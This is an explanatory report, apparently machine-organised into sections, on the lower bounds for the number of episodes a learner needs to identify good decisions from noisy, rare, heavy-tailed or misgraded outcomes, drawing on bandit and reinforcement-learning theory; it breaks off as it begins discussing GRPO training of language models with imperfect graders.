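# How many episodes it takes to learn good judgment from noisy outcomes

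## Decisions, luck and what a lower bound says

Learning from outcomes means changing how you decide based on how your earlier decisions turned out. Because of luck, a good decision can turn out badly and a poor one well, so a learner needs many attempts before its record reflects its choices more than its luck. Bandit theory and reinforcement learning theory, two related branches of statistics and computer science, provide ways to calculate how many attempts it needs.

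Suppose a system handles a stream of similar cases and can use one of two methods, A or B, on each. A succeeds 55% of the time and B 50%, but the system is not given these figures. It picks a method and observes success or failure before moving to the next case. Each case is an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, from the first decision to the observed result.

Choosing A is always the better decision, but it still fails 45% of the time. Suppose the system tries A and B once each. The probability that A succeeds and B fails, which correctly favours A, is 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275. The probability of the reverse, which wrongly favours B, is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. The other half of the time, both succeed or both fail, and the comparison is a draw. Trying each option once therefore misleads the system almost as often as it helps.

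People also confuse the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, start from the principle that information available only after a decision has no bearing on its quality. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 to 3. In one, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 participants and found a larger effect, perhaps because each participant saw only one version. (In the original, each student rated both,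 and many reported repeating their earlier answer from memory.) The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes carry information, but only across a run of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey compare learning from such a run to drawing cards from a deck to estimate the share that are red. They also grant that judging decisions by results makes sense when there is little else to go on, and a learner that receives only results is always in that position. The remaining question is how long the run has to be.

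### From one decision to several

The example with A and B is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) uses a definition with K options ("arms"), each with a fixed distribution of rewards. In every round the learner chooses one option and receives one independent draw from its distribution. The learner doesn't find out what rewards the other options would have given. This is called bandit feedback. Thompson introduced the model in 1933 for medical trials. Companies now face the two-option case when they run an A/B test, in which some visitors see one version of a web page and others see a second version.

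In most real tasks the cases differ, and a *contextual bandit* accounts for this. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes a learner who observes a context, chooses an action, and then observes a reward. If the context never changes, the problem reduces to the plain bandit. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor. The context is a patient's history and vital signs, and the action is a treatment. The doctor sees the effect of the treatment given but not of those withheld, so the doctor's own choices determine what data there are to learn from. The doctor's goal is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

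Often a learner makes several decisions before seeing any result. An *episodic decision process* (in the literature, an episodic Markov decision process) runs for H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, the action and the step number. A contextual bandit is an episodic decision process with H = 1.

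A learner given *process reward* receives a separate reward for each step, while one given *outcome reward* receives a single number at the end and has to work out which steps deserve the credit. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give clinical trials and the training of language models as examples of outcome reward. They prove that on some problems a learner needs exponentially more episodes when it lacks step-by-step rewards.

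Chen and colleagues scale rewards so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1, and this report uses that scale throughout. Much of the literature instead allows a reward of up to 1 at each *step*, so an episode of H steps can total up to H. A shortfall of ε on the 0-to-1 scale is a shortfall of Hε on the other, so converting a bound that contains 1/ε² changes it by a factor of H².

Two more quantities appear in nearly every bound. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference in expected reward between the best option and another one, which is 0.05 for A and B. The *reward variance*, σ², measures how much the outcome of one fixed decision varies by luck. For an option that succeeds with probability p, it equals p(1 − p), so it is 0.2475 for A and 0.25 for B. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so this example is about as noisy as possible on that scale. The standard deviation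 of a single result is roughly 0.5, ten times the gap. The number of episodes needed grows with the ratio σ²/Δ².

*Coverage* is how often the data include the situations and actions that occur under a good policy. If a good policy makes a particular choice in a given situation in 20% of its episodes, and the data contain that choice in only 1% of theirs, the ratio between the two is 20. Chen and colleagues use a related number, the coverability of a problem. Each data set has a largest such ratio, taken over all the policies under consideration and all pairs of situation and action. Coverability is the smallest value this largest ratio can have when the data can be chosen freely.

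### Probably approximately correct, or losing little on the way

The number of episodes needed depends on what counts as having learned. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) define it for a learner that runs for some number of episodes, stops, and outputs a policy. The learner is (ε, δ)-PAC if this policy has at most a δ probability of falling short of the best one by ε or more. The learner's *sample complexity* is the number of episodes it runs before stopping.

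For A and B, set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. B falls short by 0.05, so the learner has to name A in at least 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. With ε = 0.1, the tolerance is wider than the gap, so either answer passes and the learner needs no episodes. The tolerance and the gap are therefore worth comparing before relying on any episode count.

One can also fix the number of episodes in advance and ask how small the probability of a wrong answer can be. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two framings and find that they do not always need the same number of episodes. With two success-or-failure options, stopping only once the evidence suffices needs more, contrary to what classical statistics would suggest.

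A different goal is to lose as little as possible while learning. *Regret* is the expected total reward from always choosing the best option minus the learner's expected total reward. Over 1,000 cases, a system that always chose B would have a regret of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 successes, and one that alternated would have 25. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts trials for a severe disease with a cosmetics firm's tests of several cream formulas. Every wrong choice in the disease trial counts because the participants need a cure, while the firm cares only about the formula it ends up selling.

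Keeping regret low conflicts with making the best possible final recommendation. Over n rounds, a learner should try each inferior option only about log n times to keep regret low, but should try each option a number of times proportional to n to make the best recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with three or more options, the lower the regret a method guarantees, the worse its final recommendation must be on some arrangement of the options. The conflict is milder with two options. In *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018) compare a method that tries both options equally often until the difference is clear with one that always takes the option whose plausible best-case average is highest. The second method has half the guaranteed regret of the first when it decides, but no guarantee on when it will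 decide. These guarantees are one-sided, though simulations in the same paper show the same pattern.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, showed that no learner can have both guarantees in full. Their version of PAC caps the number of poor choices a learner ever makes, and their argument applies to A and B. Suppose a learner is guaranteed, with high probability, to choose B only a limited number of times when A succeeds 55% of the time and B 50%. Then some run of bad results with B makes it drop B for good. If B in fact succeeds 60% of the time, the same run can still happen, but less often. When it does, the learner drops B and loses 0.05 per case forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of cases.

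The PAC criterion is the natural choice for a system that is trained first and then used, because mistakes in training use up episodes but do little other harm. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) defends the same choice for experiments with a fixed trial period. It also notes that, if the criterion is regret instead, a learner that can choose its own contexts can do well by returning to a single context every time, having learned one good action there and nothing about the other contexts.

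### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm needs no more than a certain number of episodes on any problem in a given class. A *lower bound* gives a number of episodes below which no algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, can succeed on every problem in the class.

The claim would be false without the words "on every problem of the class." A learner that ignores all evidence and always answers "A" is right after zero episodes if A is better than B. Bubeck and colleagues note that such a learner will sometimes have the best strategy by chance, and they word their theorem to allow for a reordering of the options. If the labels are swapped, this learner is always wrong. It therefore can't be right on every problem in a class that contains both versions, and the bound for that class measures how much evidence a learner needs to tell them apart.

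There are two ways to state such a bound. Under a *worst-case* or *minimax* bound, every algorithm needs N episodes on at least one problem in the class. Theorists prove such a bound by building a family of deliberately hard problems. In the family that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues built, the learner must leave a waiting state at the right moment, walk down a branching tree to the right leaf and take the right action there. Only that combination raises the chance of reaching a rewarding state slightly above one half. The construction behaves like a bandit with about H × S × A options, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The resulting bound, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, grows as (HSA/ε²) log(1/δ) when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

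A *problem-specific* bound considers only algorithms that are PAC across the whole class, which excludes the lucky guesser, and gives the minimum number of episodes any of them needs on one particular problem. Kaufmann and colleagues prove bounds of this kind. Their bound is far lower when A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10% than when the rates are 55% and 50%, whereas a worst-case bound over a class that includes near-ties is high in both cases. A high worst-case bound is therefore weak evidence that a given task is hard, because the task may be one of the easy ones in the class.

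The description of the class must also include what the learner knows beforehand. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1945 result of Wald's about two options with normally distributed rewards and equal, known variance. If the learner knows both averages but not which belongs to which option, it needs on average about a quarter of the draws (for small δ) that it would need for the same options with unknown averages, because it has fewer possibilities to exclude.

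A lower bound can also be correct but useless as an estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a worst-case result by Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in which finding the m best of K options takes at least K/(18375 ε²) × log(m/8δ) draws. For the ten best of 100 options, with ε and δ both at 0.05, that comes to about seven draws, but no learner could find the ten best after trying only seven options. The formula does correctly show how the number of draws needed grows with K and 1/ε².

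The gap between a lower bound and the number of episodes that suffice for some algorithm limits how much either can be improved. If every algorithm needs at least N episodes and N provably suffice for one of them, there is no gap and the bound is *tight*. For two options with normal rewards and equal known variance, Kaufmann and colleagues show that a stopping rule published by Robbins in 1970 matches their lower bound as δ shrinks, including the constant factor. For success-or-failure rewards, as with A and B, a method that tries both options equally often comes close to the bound. An algorithm also matches the bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, but only up to a constant factor.

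Lower bounds this close to what known algorithms achieve are more common for single decisions than for long sequences. Foster and Rakhlin call the worst-case theory of single-decision problems essentially complete and describe problems that unfold over many steps as the current frontier. Where the bounds nearly match, a better algorithm can reduce the number of episodes by no more than the remaining gap. A narrower class, as in Wald's case, can reduce it further, as can feedback that reveals more than one result per episode.

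## Why small differences are expensive to detect

Suppose option A succeeds 55% of the time and option B 50%. A learner that must identify the better option with 95% confidence, whatever the true success rates are, needs at least about 2,100 episodes on average to do so here. This lower bound comes from comparing the actual success rates with hypothetical ones under which B is better.

### The evidence in one result

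In a swapped world, A would succeed 50% of the time and B 55%. The learner doesn't know which world it is in. If its error probability is at most δ = 0.05 in both, it names A as better at least 95% of the time in the actual world and at most 5% of the time in the swapped one. Its method is the same in both worlds, so only the results it observes can produce this difference.

If the learner tries A, a success has probability 0.55 in the actual world and 0.50 in the swapped one, a ratio of 1.1, which favours the actual world. A failure has probabilities 0.45 and 0.50, a ratio of 0.9, which favours the swapped world. Ratios from independent results multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are +0.095 for a success and −0.105 for a failure. In the actual world the average is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 = 0.0050 per try. This average is the KL divergence between the two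 distributions of results, and it measures how fast evidence against the swapped world accumulates as the learner tries A. A try of B adds almost exactly the same amount.

The learner's answers show how much evidence it needs in total. Somebody who saw only the final answer, "A" or "B", could already distinguish the worlds quite well, because "A" is the usual answer in one and a rare answer in the other. For two yes-or-no events with probabilities x and y, the KL divergence is

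kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

With x = δ and y = 1 − δ, this simplifies to (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. The learner works out its answer from its results, and processing data cannot add information about which world the data came from. The results must therefore contain at least 2.65 units of evidence on average.

Arguments of this kind go back to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. Kaufmann and colleagues condensed them into one inequality, which for two options reads

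E[N_A] × KL(A, A′) + E[N_B] × KL(B, B′) ≥ kl(P(names A), P′(names A)).

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the learner tries each option before stopping, and E[ ] is the average over repetitions in the actual world. A and B are the reward distributions in the actual world, and P is the probability there. A′, B′ and P′ are the same quantities in the imagined world. The left side is the expected number of tries of each option times the evidence per try. A theorem of Wald's on sums with a random number of terms shows that this product is valid even when the learner uses its results to decide when to stop.

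The lemma's one condition is that any result possible in one world is also possible in the other. Without some restriction on the distributions, there would be no useful bound. Chen, Li and Qiao (2016) point out in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* that a single sample could then separate two distributions whose averages are very close.

For the swapped world, each episode yields about 0.0050 units whichever option the learner picks, so the learner needs at least 2.65/0.0050, or about 530, episodes.

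### The hardest world to rule out

The figure of 530 applies to Wald's case, where the learner knows that the success rates are 55% and 50% but not which is which. A learner who doesn't know the rates has to rule out more possible pairs of rates, and some of these are closer to the actual pair than the swapped pair is.

Kaufmann and colleagues use a world in which A drops to just below 52.5% and B rises to just above it. B is now the better option, but each success rate has moved only half as far as in the swap. Halving the distance cuts the evidence per try to a quarter, about 0.00125, so the learner needs four times as many episodes.

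The general formula is simplest for Gaussian (normally distributed) rewards with the same variance σ² for both options. The KL divergence between two such distributions with averages m and m′ is (m − m′)²/(2σ²). In the midpoint world each average has moved by Δ/2, so every try yields Δ²/(8σ²). Putting this into the lemma gives

(E[N_A] + E[N_B]) × Δ²/(8σ²) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

and therefore

expected episodes ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

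Other imagined worlds give correct but weaker bounds. Lowering A alone until it is just worse than B bounds the number of tries of A, and separately raising B alone bounds the number of tries of B. Adding the two bounds gives 4σ²/Δ² instead of 8σ²/Δ².

With σ = 0.5, which is close to the spread of a coin flip, 8σ² equals 2. For an error probability of δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.05, the bound is 2/0.0025 × 2.65 = 2,120 episodes. The table gives rounded values for other gaps and error probabilities.

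| Gap (Δ) | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 530 | 900 | 1,380 |
| 0.05 | 2,120 | 3,600 | 5,510 |
| 0.01 | 53,000 | 90,100 | 137,900 |

These values are approximations for A and B, because successes and failures are not Gaussian. The exact calculation gives about 2,114 episodes. It uses the success rate that is equally hard to distinguish from 55% and from 50%, which is almost exactly 52.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues show that for small gaps the Gaussian formula works with the variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This variance is much lower than 0.25 when both options nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

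The bound of 2,120 episodes applies only to learners that keep their error below 5% at every gap. A learner designed for a gap known in advance can need fewer. For a gap of 0.05, a standard sample-size calculation gives 541 tries of each option, or 1,082 episodes in total, and a learner that then picks the option with the higher average is right 95% of the time. At a gap of 0.01, the same number of tries leads to the wrong choice 37% of the time.

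### Gap, confidence and the choice of what to try

Halving the gap quadruples the number of tries needed because it weakens the evidence in two ways. Each result is half as strong as evidence, and the surplus of results favouring the correct world also halves, so the average evidence per try falls to a quarter. Similarly, after n tries of one option, its observed average typically differs from the true one by σ/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 tries when σ = 0.5. Detecting a gap half as large requires halving this error, which takes four times as many tries.

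Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than detecting a smaller gap. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 makes errors fifty times rarer and multiplies the number of episodes by 2.6, while a gap five times smaller multiplies it by 25. Each further batch of a fixed size divides the probability of error by roughly the same factor, because ratios of probabilities multiply from one episode to the next. At a gap of 0.05, about 1,900 more episodes reduce the probability of error from 1% to 0.1%, and a similar number reduce it to 0.01%.

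Kaufmann and colleagues also use the lemma to limit how differently a learner can behave in two worlds after a short run. After 100 episodes with A and B, a learner can be at most about 50 percentage points more likely to name A in the actual world than in the swapped one. No learner can therefore be right more than about 75% of the time in both worlds. A learner that tries each option 50 times and picks the one with the higher average is right about 69% of the time.

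No rule for choosing each try based on earlier results can beat the lemma's bound, because the lemma involves only the expected number of tries of each option. In the midpoint world, a try of A and a try of B yield the same evidence when the variances are equal, so only the total number of tries matters. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly find that trying both options equally often is optimal for Gaussian rewards with equal variances.

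The noisier option should get more of the tries. For two Gaussian options with known variances, the best split gives each a share proportional to its standard deviation. The learner can fix these shares in advance, as Qin notes in *Open Problem* (2022), so adjusting them in response to results doesn't help here either. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, five tries in six should go to the noisier option. An even split needs 44% more episodes in this case, and it never needs more than twice as many.

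A learner that checks its results as it goes can stop early when the gap is 0.10 and continue when it is 0.01, without knowing the gap beforehand. With more than two options, it can also use early results to stop trying the worst ones.

### A method that reaches the bound

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) gives a method that matches the lower bound in one specific sense. The paper states the bound for any number of options. For each way of dividing the tries among the options, the hardest case is the world with a different best option that those tries distinguish least well from the true one. The division that yields the most evidence against its hardest case determines the minimum number of episodes. For two Gaussian options with equal variances, each option gets half the tries and the minimum is the 8σ²/Δ² bound.

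Their method, Track-and-Stop, is designed to follow these ideal shares. The shares depend on the true averages, which the learner doesn't know, so after each episode it recalculates the shares from its current estimates of the averages. It then tries the option furthest behind its share, unless some option has had fewer than roughly √t tries after t episodes, in which case it tries that one. Without this exception, a few early failures could make the learner neglect a good option and never correct its estimate.

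To decide when to stop, the learner compares how well two sets of averages fit its results. The first is the best-fitting set overall, and the second is the best-fitting set in which some rival is at least as good as the current leader. The learner stops and picks the leader once the logarithm of the ratio of the first fit to the second exceeds a threshold. For two success-or-failure options, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of ln(2t/δ) after t tries keeps the error probability at or below δ, however the learner chooses its tries.

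Track-and-Stop matches the lower bound in the limit of small δ, meaning that its expected number of episodes divided by ln(1/δ) approaches the smallest value any method can achieve. At ordinary confidence levels, it can still need many more episodes than the bound. Ignoring random fluctuations, a learner that uses the threshold ln(2t/δ) on A and B with δ = 0.05 stops after about 10,300 episodes, roughly five times the bound of 2,120. Even at δ = 10⁻²⁰, a far lower error rate than any practical application needs, it takes about 25% more episodes than the bound.

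The excess comes mainly from the t inside the logarithm, which is needed because the learner checks its evidence after every episode. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a misleading lead. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two Gaussian options with a gap of 0.01 and a variance of 0.25, the hardest case in the table. With a similar threshold, ln(t/δ), runs were about three times as long as with less cautious thresholds that had comparable error rates. A threshold of ln(1/δ), which would suit a single check at a time fixed in advance, was too low, because on difficult problems its error rate could exceed the stated δ.

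Track-and-Stop performs better in simulations than the proven threshold suggests. Garivier and Kaufmann tested it on four options with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, at δ = 0.1, a confidence level that people might really use. It needed about 4,050 episodes on average over 3,000 runs, while two earlier methods needed about 8,400 and 9,600. The lower bound for this problem is about 1,740 episodes, so the best method known at the time needed about 2.3 times the lower bound.

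Part of the remaining excess is unavoidable when the gap is very small. Farrell proved this in 1964, in a theorem that Chen, Li and Qiao cite. If δ stays fixed while the gap shrinks, a learner that doesn't know the gap needs a number of episodes that grows as (1/Δ²) ln ln(1/Δ), slightly faster than 1/Δ². The double logarithm grows only from 1.5 at a gap of 0.01 to 2.2 at a gap of 0.0001, so it matters far less than the 1/Δ² factor. For any given gap, some method avoids the extra factor, but no single method avoids it at every gap.

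The theory is less complete when the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Qin described the general case as open in 2022. But for two Gaussian options with known variances, Kaufmann and colleagues had already found the same constant, 8σ²/Δ², whether or not the number of episodes was fixed in advance.

### When a nearly best option will do

If A is only 0.01 better than B, choosing B does little harm, so using 53,000 episodes to avoid it seems wasteful. Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, observe that a learner required to identify the best option will, with high probability, never stop if two options are exactly equal. They consider it more natural to look for an option within a tolerance ε of the best.

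Tolerance changes only one step of the derivation. To make A an unacceptable answer, the imagined world now has to put B ahead by ε, so the two averages together have to move by Δ + ε. Each moves half of that, and for Gaussian rewards the constant becomes

8σ²/(Δ + ε)².

The tolerance works like a head start for the best option. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) likewise reduces a problem that allows a tolerance to an easier one that doesn't.

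Since Δ + ε lies between the larger of the gap Δ and the tolerance ε and twice that value, the larger one determines the number of episodes to within a factor of four. With a gap of 0.01, a tolerance of 0.05 reduces the formula's result from 53,000 episodes to about 1,470. A tolerance also limits how large the bound can get. With ε = 0.05, the bound is highest when the options are tied, at 8σ²/ε² × 2.65 = 2,120 episodes.

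Garivier and Kaufmann prove the bound for every δ when the gap is at least as large as the tolerance ε. When the gap is smaller, either answer is acceptable and the learner may give A on some runs and B on others, so the simple comparison of answers no longer works. Their proof for this case holds only as δ shrinks towards zero, and only if the rule for choosing tries doesn't depend on δ. The 1,470 is therefore an estimate of scale. Even when both answers are acceptable, the learner has to collect enough evidence to rule out a gap larger than the tolerance, unless it knows beforehand that the gap is within it.

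The objection is right for a decision that comes up a few hundred times with modest stakes, but it is weaker when small advantages accumulate. If a system handles a million cases and chooses B over an option whose success rate is 0.01 higher, it loses 10,000 successes. To detect an advantage of that size while ignoring any smaller one, the learner can set ε = 0.01. It then needs at least 13,250 episodes if the gap is exactly 0.01, and about 53,000 if there is no gap.

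More cases also provide more chances to learn, but the possible total loss from an undetected gap still grows. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound without a tolerance is 5.3/Δ². A learner with 10,000 cases therefore can't count on detecting a gap below about 0.023, and always choosing the wrong option at that gap would lose about 230 successes. With a million cases, the smallest detectable gap falls to 0.0023, but the possible loss rises to 2,300 successes.

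Small advantages can also add up within a single task. If good judgment on a task consists of twenty separate choices, each worth 0.01, a learner that tolerates a loss of 0.01 on every choice may end up 0.20 below the best policy. To keep the total loss to 0.01, it could lose at most 0.0005 on each choice. The upper bound on the number of episodes for one choice, taken alone, would be 400 times higher.

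High stakes have a similar effect even when there is only one choice to make. Suppose one version of an operation kills 8% of patients and another kills 7%. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the gap is 0.01, and a tolerance of more than 0.01 would treat the two as equivalent, even though the difference is 100 deaths over 10,000 patients. Because most patients survive either way, the variance is only about 0.07, which lowers the bound at δ = 0.05 from 53,000 to about 14,700 operations. A hospital willing to ignore differences smaller than one percentage point would still need about 3,700.

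## Rare, extreme and misgraded outcomes

The bound of 2,120 episodes for A and B applies to outcomes that are almost as random as a coin flip. Outcomes can also be nearly always good, occasionally enormous, or wrongly recorded, and each possibility affects how many episodes a learner needs.

### Rare failures

Suppose procedure C fails 0.1% of the time and procedure D fails 0.2%. Almost every outcome is a success, so the variance is small, about 0.001 for C and 0.002 for D, but the gap between the failure rates is also only 0.001. With an average variance of 0.0015, the two-option formula gives 8 × 0.0015/0.001² × 2.65, or about 31,800 episodes at δ = 0.05. The exact calculation for success-or-failure outcomes gives about 31,000.

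The low variance helps a great deal, since a gap of 0.001 would take 5.3 million episodes if both options succeeded about half the time. C and D still need 15 times as many episodes as A and B, although D fails twice as often as C. As failures become rarer, the variance shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, but the squared gap shrinks in proportion to the square of that rate. When one option fails twice as often as the other, the bound is about 32 divided by the lower failure rate. If the options fail once and twice in a million episodes, the bound is 32 million episodes.

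Such a comparison is easier to plan by counting failures rather than episodes. A learner that splits 31,000 episodes evenly sees about 16 failures of C and 31 of D. The comparison needs about the same total, just under 50, at any low failure rate, as long as D fails twice as often as C.

Shorter trials are unreliable. If each procedure is tried 1,000 times, there is a 13.5% chance that D never fails. D fails less often than C in about 18% of such trials, and equally often in another 21%.

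### When luck disappears

If outcomes involve no luck, trying each option once shows which is better. Even then, a learner that makes several decisions per episode has to find out what each action does in each state.

Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how the cost of learning falls as an episodic decision process becomes less random. Their results are about regret, and they assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Let V be the highest variance of total reward under any policy. Over K episodes, their algorithm loses at most about

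√(V × S × A × K) + Γ × S × A,

leaving out logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Γ is the largest number of different states that a single action can lead to. They also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm and every level of variance V, there is a problem with about that much variance on which the algorithm loses at least on the order of √(V × S × A × K).

Dividing the regret by K gives the average loss per episode. A learner that outputs one of its past policies at random has this average as its expected shortfall. Setting the average equal to ε gives roughly

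V × S × A/ε² + Γ × S × A/ε

episodes. The first term is the familiar ratio of variance to squared difference, multiplied by the number of pairs of state and action. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.05, it is 100,000 at V = 0.25 and 1,000 at V = 0.0025. The second term does not depend on V and is at least 20,000 in both cases. In this guarantee, then, reducing luck stops helping much once V is below about Γε.

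In a fully deterministic problem, the algorithm's regret is on the order of S × A, which matches a known lower bound. An episode can lose at most 1, so a loss of that size takes on the order of S × A episodes, or about 1,000 in the example. Zhou and colleagues list mazes and many Atari games as deterministic problems. Their second algorithm, which doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, has a weaker guarantee, because its bound on regret grows with the fourth root of K even in a deterministic problem.

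Some randomness doesn't make learning harder. In one of the paper's examples, every action moves the learner to a random state, but all states offer the same future rewards. A second measure of variance counts only randomness that changes how much reward an optimal policy can still collect. It is zero in this example. The upper bound holds with whichever of the two measures is smaller.

In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) study the case where transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, their bound has one term that shrinks to zero as the variance does and another on the order of S × A × H. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term. The factor H appears because an action's effect must be learned separately at each step.

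### Rewards without a ceiling

Profits and book sales have no natural maximum, so they do not fit a 0-to-1 scale. For example, an investor might put 1 unit of money into each of many small companies, of which nine in ten return nothing and the rest return at least 5. If the probability of a return above x is 0.1 × (5/x)^1.5 for x ≥ 5, the average return is 1.5, but the variance is infinite.

In a record of 1,000 investments, the largest return is typically about 108, which alone adds 0.11 to the average. In a record of a million, it is about 10,800 and adds 0.011. Making the record a thousand times longer reduces the effect of the largest return only tenfold, whereas the error of an average would fall by a factor of about 32 if the variance were finite. Short records also tend to understate how good the strategy is, because more than a fifth of the true average comes from returns above 108,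 and 37% of records with 1,000 investments contain no such return.

How slowly an average settles depends on which *moments* of the reward are finite. The moment of order k is the average of the reward's absolute value raised to the power k. The variance is finite only if the moment of order 2 is finite. The investor's returns have finite moments only below order 1.5.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) assumes only that the rewards' moments up to order 1 + a are finite, for some a between 0 and 1. They show that finite variance (a = 1) is enough for regret of the same order as with bounded rewards, even if the reward has no maximum. For smaller a, they prove that the best achievable regret is worse.

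*Visible Tails* (2026) lists the bound for each inferior option as (u/Δ)^(1/a) × log T over T rounds, where u is an upper limit on the moment of order 1 + a. Every try of an inferior option costs Δ, so dividing by Δ gives the number of tries. It grows as

(1/Δ)^((1+a)/a).

This is 1/Δ² for a = 1, 1/Δ³ for a = 0.5 and 1/Δ⁵ for a = 0.25.

Comparing two worlds shows where the exponent comes from. In both, a safe option always pays 0.05. A risky option pays nothing in the actual world, but in the imagined world it occasionally pays a jackpot and averages 0.10. The options therefore differ by 0.05 on average in both worlds, but the safe one is better in the actual world and the risky one is better in the imagined world. Because no jackpot ever appears in the actual world, the learner can rule out the imagined world only by trying the risky option so many times that a jackpot would probably have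 appeared. Each try provides evidence about equal to the probability of a jackpot in the imagined world, so at δ = 0.05 the learner needs at least 2.65 divided by that probability in tries.

| a | Jackpot | Probability per try | Tries needed | Effect of halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 265 | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,650 | 8 times as many |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 265,000 | 32 times as many |

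In each row, the moment of order 1 + a equals 1, so a learner given only the bound that this moment is at most 1 can't rule out such a jackpot in advance. The lower-bound proof in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) also uses rare, large payoffs, and its evidence per try shrinks with the same power of Δ.

The algorithms that achieve these rates must be given a and u in advance, as *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) points out. Those values are hard to estimate from a short record because they depend on successes that the record probably doesn't include.

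Capping the reward restores the 1/Δ² rate, but it can change which option is best. With returns capped at 50, an investor would treat a company that returned 10,000 like one that returned 50. Dividing all rewards by the largest possible payoff keeps the order of the options but shrinks the gap. If that payoff is 10,000, a gap of 0.05 becomes 0.000005.

### A grader with fixed error rates

So far, the learner has seen the true outcome of every episode. In practice, a person or a program has to record the outcome, and may record it wrongly. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results, can miss bugs, and an answer checker can reject a correct answer because of its format.

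Suppose a grader accepts a fixed share of correct answers and a smaller fixed share of wrong ones. The difference between these shares is the grader's informativeness, J. A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. If an option is correct with probability p, the grader accepts its answers with probability

p × (share of correct accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong accepted) = (share of wrong accepted) + J × p.

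The first term is the same for every option, so it cancels when two options are compared, and a true gap of Δ becomes JΔ. If both options are accepted about half the time, the variance stays near 0.25 and the number of episodes needed grows as 1/J². The table applies this to A and B with the two error rates equal.

| J | A accepted | B accepted | Minimum episodes (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 2,120 |
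| 0.6 | 53% | 50% | 5,890 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 50% | 53,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| −0.2 | 49% | 50% | More episodes favour B |

Luck in the outcome works the same way. If A is the correct decision, it succeeds 55% of the time and the wrong decision succeeds 50% of the time, so grading decisions by whether they succeed gives J = 0.05. A faulty record of the outcome acts as a second grader after the first, and their J values multiply.

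The 1/J² rule underestimates the number of episodes needed when events are rare. Suppose a grader catches every failure of C and D but also reports 1% of successes as failures. Its J is 0.99, so under the rule the number of episodes should rise by about 2%. But the reported failure rates become about 1.1% and 1.2%, and most reported failures are false alarms. The variance is more than seven times as high, so the bound rises from about 32,000 episodes to about 245,000.

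Knowing the error rates doesn't lower these numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a corrected reward: take the observed grade, subtract the share of wrong answers accepted, and divide by J. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, so the gap is Δ again. But dividing by J increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the gap, 1/J, so the ratio of noise to gap is unchanged.

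### Training language models on wrong grades

Several groups have tested how grading errors affect language models, mostly using a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to one problem, and a grader scores them. The method standardises the scores within each group to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

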